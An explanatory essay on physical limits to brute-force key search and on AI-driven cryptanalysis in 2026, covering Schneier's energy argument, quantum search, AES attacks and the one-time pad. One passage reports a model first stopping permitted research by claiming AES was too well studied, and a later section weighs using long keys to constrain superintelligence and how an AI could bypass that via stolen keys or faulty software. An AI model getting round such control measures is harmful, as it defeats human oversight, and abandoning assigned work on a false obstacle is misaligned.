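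Better circuits are unlikely to make much difference. Kotukh (2026), in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation*, compares AES-128 circuits published since 2020 and finds that their depths differ by a factor of only about 1.8. Designers have made more progress on reducing width, the number of qubits, but narrower circuits do not shorten the search. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) still lists 6,681 logical qubits for an attack on AES-256, while *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs* (2025) implements the cipher itself with 392.

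Energy is a much smaller obstacle. Suppose error correction erases one bit for every qubit in every layer. On Jaques and colleagues' figures, a search by one machine would then erase 6×10^45 bits, which takes at least 1.6×10^23 joules at 2.7 K. The Sun emits that much in under half a millisecond. Even if error correction erased a million times as many bits, the Sun's output over seven minutes would be enough. The long sequence of steps in the search, rather than Landauer's principle, therefore protects a 256-bit key from a quantum computer.

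### Waiting for a colder universe

The minimum energy in Schneier's argument falls as the universe cools, but never reaches zero. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation that sets a minimum temperature of about 2×10^-30 K. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes about 10^30 times less energy than it does now. All 2^256 erasures would need about 3×10^24 joules, which the Sun emits in eight milliseconds.

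Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković made this point in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016), offering it as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. Advanced civilisations might be saving their resources and lying dormant until computation takes less energy. An attacker who did the same would have to store energy for roughly a trillion years. The search would also be slow, since at the minimum temperature heat alone would move a Brownian computer forward less than one step every hundred billion years.

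Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that there is no need to wait. The entropy of an erased bit can go into systems far from equilibrium instead of the background radiation. The universe today is full of such systems, and they can take up one bit of entropy for each bit erased, whatever the background temperature.

This seems right, and it means that the 3 K minimum does not strictly hold even now, which further weakens Schneier's argument. For example, a black hole with the mass of the Sun is about 40 million times colder than the background radiation, although it would absorb heat at that temperature extremely slowly. The number of possible erasures is still limited, but the limit is far higher. Converting all the matter within the cosmic horizon to energy would allow about 2^406 erasures at the minimum temperature.

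### The longest key under each limit

The table gives the longest key that a search could find with certainty. For searches without a quantum computer, each key takes one step or one erasure.

| Limit | Assumptions | Longest key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schneier, sunlight | 32 years of the Sun's output, kT per key at 3.2 K | 192 bits |
| One quantum computer running AES | 2^96 layers per millennium for ten billion years | 215 bits |
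| Schneier, supernova | 10^51 erg, kT per key at 3.2 K | 219 bits |
| Riedinger, irreversible machine | Dyson sphere for 5 billion years, erasure at 2.7 K | 220 bits |
| Bremermann | Earth's mass, all of it computing, for one year | 273 bits |
| Landauer, cosmic horizon | All matter turned into energy, erasure at 2.7 K | 306 bits |
| Leichter | Everything within 100 light-years, for 100 years | 315 bits |
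| Landauer, cold future | Dyson sphere for 5 billion years, energy stored until the universe is coldest | 320 bits |
| Riedinger, data centre | 65 MW for 5 years, free oracle, no errors | 385 bits |
| Lloyd | The observable universe since the Big Bang | 405 bits |
| Landauer, cosmic horizon, cold future | All matter turned into energy, erasure at the minimum temperature | 406 bits |
| Riedinger, Dyson sphere | 5 billion years, free oracle, no errors | 630 bits |
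| Riedinger, cosmic horizon | All matter turned into energy, 100 trillion years, free oracle, no errors | 830 bits |

Only four of these limits rule out a 256-bit search. Three of them assume that every key requires the energy of a bit change or an erasure at about 3 K, and that the attacker has no more than the energy of a star. The other assumes that the attacker has only one quantum computer. All thirteen rule out a 1,000-bit search, but the last does so partly because Riedinger assumes the search ends when stars stop forming. Each doubling of the time adds two bits, so the same ideal machine would reach 1,000 bits if it could keep running for about 4×10^39 years.

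## What the argument says about a superintelligent attacker

A limit set by physics applies to every attacker, however clever. That makes it attractive to anyone looking for something a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could not do. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Intelligence does not change the laws of physics.
2. The laws of physics rule out a search through all keys of a certain length.
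3. A superintelligence therefore cannot read a message encrypted with a key of that length.

Omohundro's *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits* (2014) uses Lloyd's estimate of about 10^122 operations since the Big Bang to conclude that the universe, even as a quantum computer, could not try every combination of 500 bits. Omohundro called this good news for anyone designing infrastructure to constrain future superintelligences, because none of them could break a system that requires a brute-force search for a 500-bit key. In 2023 Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark made a broader case for controlling advanced AI with mathematical proofs, which no amount of intelligence can overturn.

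The second step needs a longer key than Omohundro chose. Omohundro counted one operation per key, but Grover's algorithm needs only about 2^250 operations for a 500-bit key, far fewer than Lloyd's total. Searching for a 1,000-bit key would exceed every limit in the table above, and a key of that length is hardly more trouble to use. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, because showing that an attacker can't search through the keys doesn't show that it can't read the message.

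### Solving the problem another way

The 129-digit number factored in 1994 shows how much a better method than brute force can help. Its smaller prime factor has 64 digits, so an attacker who tried one divisor after another would need about 2^211 attempts. By Schneier's figures, 32 years of the sun's energy is enough to count only to 2^192. Yet about 600 volunteers factored the number in less than a year on ordinary computers. They avoided trying most of the divisors by using the quadratic sieve, a method of finding two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number.

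For the same reason, Schneier's argument does not cover RSA key lengths. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that an RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and that RSA's security depends on how hard those primes are to recover. The key length is the size of that product, which is a poor guide to how much work an attacker must do. NIST rates a 2,048-bit RSA key as about as strong as a 112-bit symmetric key, and a better factoring method would lower that rating even though the physical limits on computation would stay the same.

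The same gap has come up in online debates about AI risk, where a computational physicist complained that stories of AI takeover ignore how quickly calculations become impossible. Describing the quantum state of 28 electrons in a salt crystal, with only ten points in each dimension, takes about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the universe. The physicist also thought that a week of chatting with someone would not give an AI enough information to reliably guess that person's password, of up to ten characters, on the first try.

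Critics replied that the password example only works because the AI has nothing but the chat log, and that a real attacker would look for a bug in the system that checks the password. One of them added that a proof of intractability under certain rules only means the AI must find a way around them. The physicist agreed hacking was the smarter method but objected that anyone can defend any plan, however absurd, by saying a superintelligence would think of something else. People who believe in another route should have to show that it exists.

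That is a reasonable demand. For encrypted messages, it is also easy to meet.

### Weak keys, stolen keys and faulty software

The attacker's simplest route is to exploit a guessable key. One participant in the debate recalled trying to guess about ten passwords and getting two right on the first attempt. Omohundro's post includes a sample key of 84 characters, which would contain 504 bits of randomness if a machine had picked each character at random. But 43 are letters from the middle row of a keyboard, and a random key would have about 24. Omohundro probably typed it by hand, so an attacker who knows how people type would have far fewer than 2^504 keys to try.

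An attacker can also steal the key. The sender and the recipient both need it, so at some point it is in a device's memory, usually along with the message. Someone who controls that device can copy the key and the message without searching through possible keys.

Faulty software can leak a key. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a server by timing its replies. AI is already good at finding errors in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. The algorithms were sound, but programmers had implemented them incorrectly.

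### How well AES has held up

Cryptanalysis exploits weaknesses in the cipher itself. The best known attack on the full AES-256 dates essentially from 2011, when cryptographers found a way to reuse parts of the computation across groups of keys. Their attack takes about 2^254.4 encryptions, a third of the work of brute force, and later refinements have saved only a little more. These savings are too small to affect Schneier's argument in practice.

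A much faster attack exists, but it requires conditions that a well-designed system never provides. According to *Breaking the Estream Finalists and AES Modes of Operation* (2012), it takes 2^99 steps if the attacker can obtain decryptions under four keys related in a particular way and can control how the cipher derives its internal keys. Under those conditions, mathematics alone reduces the strength of a 256-bit key by 157 bits. At one erasure per step, the minimum energy for the attack at room temperature is only about 500 kilowatt-hours.

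AI made its first notable progress against AES in July 2026, which Live Science (*AI found a weakness*) and other outlets covered in August. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and the AI model Mythos attacked a version with only seven. The attack stores intermediate results in a large table for later lookup. At one stage, earlier attacks had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attack doesn't have to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

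According to Anthropic, early runs ended with the model reporting that AES was too well studied to attack, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to continue. It then found the main idea in three days. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. He wrote in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack still takes 2^89 cipher operations, and that the victim must first encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker. The main obstacle is the victim's encryption. The Bitcoin network computes 2^89 hashes in about a week, but encrypting 2^105 blocks at the same speed would take over 1,200 years.

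The attack also breaks no more rounds of the cipher than earlier attacks did. Conference slides by Sun, List and Zhang (2026) give seven rounds as the best result for recovering AES-128 keys. Cryptographers had already reached seven rounds by about 2000, and AES-256 has 14. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggested that the more significant result was that Mythos found no stronger attack.

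Mythos had more success against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme based on public-key cryptography that had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, it found an attack that cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38. Mythos also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a symmetric cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2^86 steps. The full LEA is still unbroken, but this shows that AI can make large advances in attacking symmetric ciphers too.

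### Schneier's optimism and Green's pessimism

Schneier no longer relies on key length alone. In a 2018 essay, he asked what cryptography would survive contact with aliens who were far better at mathematics. He imagined a variant of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds, and repeated his 1996 line that it would be secure until computers were made of something other than matter. He quoted the passage again on 30 November in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), amid rumours that an AI lab had made a codebreaking breakthrough.

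The 2018 version adds the condition that mathematics is not fundamentally different from our current understanding of it. Increasing the number of rounds from 14 to 128 makes each key about nine times slower to test, which adds only three bits of security against brute force. The extra rounds are meant to resist cryptanalysis, which physics does not limit in the same way.

In July, Green was fairly relaxed about symmetric ciphers. He compared designing one to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement, and doubted that more intelligence would be enough to undo the result. He was more worried about public-key cryptography because it depends on a handful of neatly structured problems that too few people have studied.

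By October, Green wrote that AI might vastly outperform humans against both kinds of cipher. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, replied that he was more optimistic because he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering. Clive Robinson, in the comments, was more pessimistic than either, arguing that a cryptographic system is much more than its algorithm. He pointed to fast AES code that leaks secrets and is still used in devices such as smart meters.

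For AES, the 2026 results so far favour Schneier. The margin between seven rounds and 14 is large, and a speedup of a few hundred times does not reduce it. But that margin indicates how well AES resists improvements to known attacks, and Green worries that AI will find new ones. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes a new benchmark's creators, who expect that AI attacks may soon match and in places exceed the published state of the art.

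### The December disclosures

The rumours were partly about four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two public-key standards that NIST chose because they should resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of this kind of cryptography, and that social media claims that RSA had been broken were false. The new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

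On 2 December the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes an accompanying government statement that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use.

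Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name an algorithm or publish their methods.

The weaknesses are probably in older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, though neither company has confirmed this. Both are bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography to the first half of 2027, because the new standards do not share the weaknesses. That move replaces the older public-key methods but leaves AES in place, so it would not help if AES were the problem. Schneier had considered the new lattice-based methods easier targets than RSA because mathematicians have studied them for less time. If the inference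 is right, the more urgent problem AI has found is in the older methods.

A weakness in public-key cryptography can also expose messages encrypted with AES. When a browser connects to a website, the two normally use a public-key method to agree on an AES key. An attacker who records the connection and later breaks that method can work out the AES key, however long it is.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

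In October 2026, AI also overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some problems are. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a particular value. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables.

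OpenAI's AI disproved the exponential time hypothesis with a 3-SAT algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic published in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

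An attacker can write the task of breaking AES as a 3-SAT problem. They take a known block and its encrypted form, and describe each gate of the cipher's circuit as a few conditions on its input and output bits. Any solution includes a key that encrypts the block to that form, so a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would break AES.

The October algorithms are far too slow to break AES-256. They are asymptotic results, which describe what happens as n grows without limit, but AES has a fixed size. A compact circuit for AES-256 has roughly 50,000 gates, and each gate adds a variable, although only 256 of the variables are key bits and these determine the rest. If the constant in OpenAI's formula is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, n = 50,000 gives about 2^50,000 steps, while brute force needs at most 2^256.

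The computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat the method practical 3-SAT programs already use. Those programs cannot break full AES either.

The result is still a reason not to rely on what mathematicians believe. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, doubted that the labs were hiding a way to break encryption, partly because proving a widely believed theorem does not help an attacker. An attack needs a new idea, which Cook thought took more creativity. But the October refutation was a new idea, an algorithm that a widely used hypothesis ruled out.

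### The one-time pad

Nobody has proved that AES has no fast shortcut. A general proof that ciphers with short keys are secure would settle whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science. Even without a shortcut, an attacker with unlimited computing power could break AES by trying all 2^256 keys. For an English message longer than about 80 letters, usually only one key produces readable text, so the attacker could recognise the right one.

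The one-time pad does not have this problem. The sender combines each letter of the message with one letter of a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. For every possible message of the same length, some key turns the ciphertext into that message. A five-letter ciphertext might decrypt to ENTER with one key and LEAVE with another, and since both keys are equally likely, the attacker cannot tell which is right. Trying every key produces only a list of all possible five-letter messages. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that this secrecy is perfect, and that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as much key as message.

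That requirement makes the one-time pad impractical for most purposes. Schneier points out that the pad replaces the comparatively easy problem of designing a good cipher with the much harder problem of distributing and guarding keys. Two people who want to exchange a terabyte of messages must first secretly share a terabyte of random key, and an attacker who copies that key can read every message.
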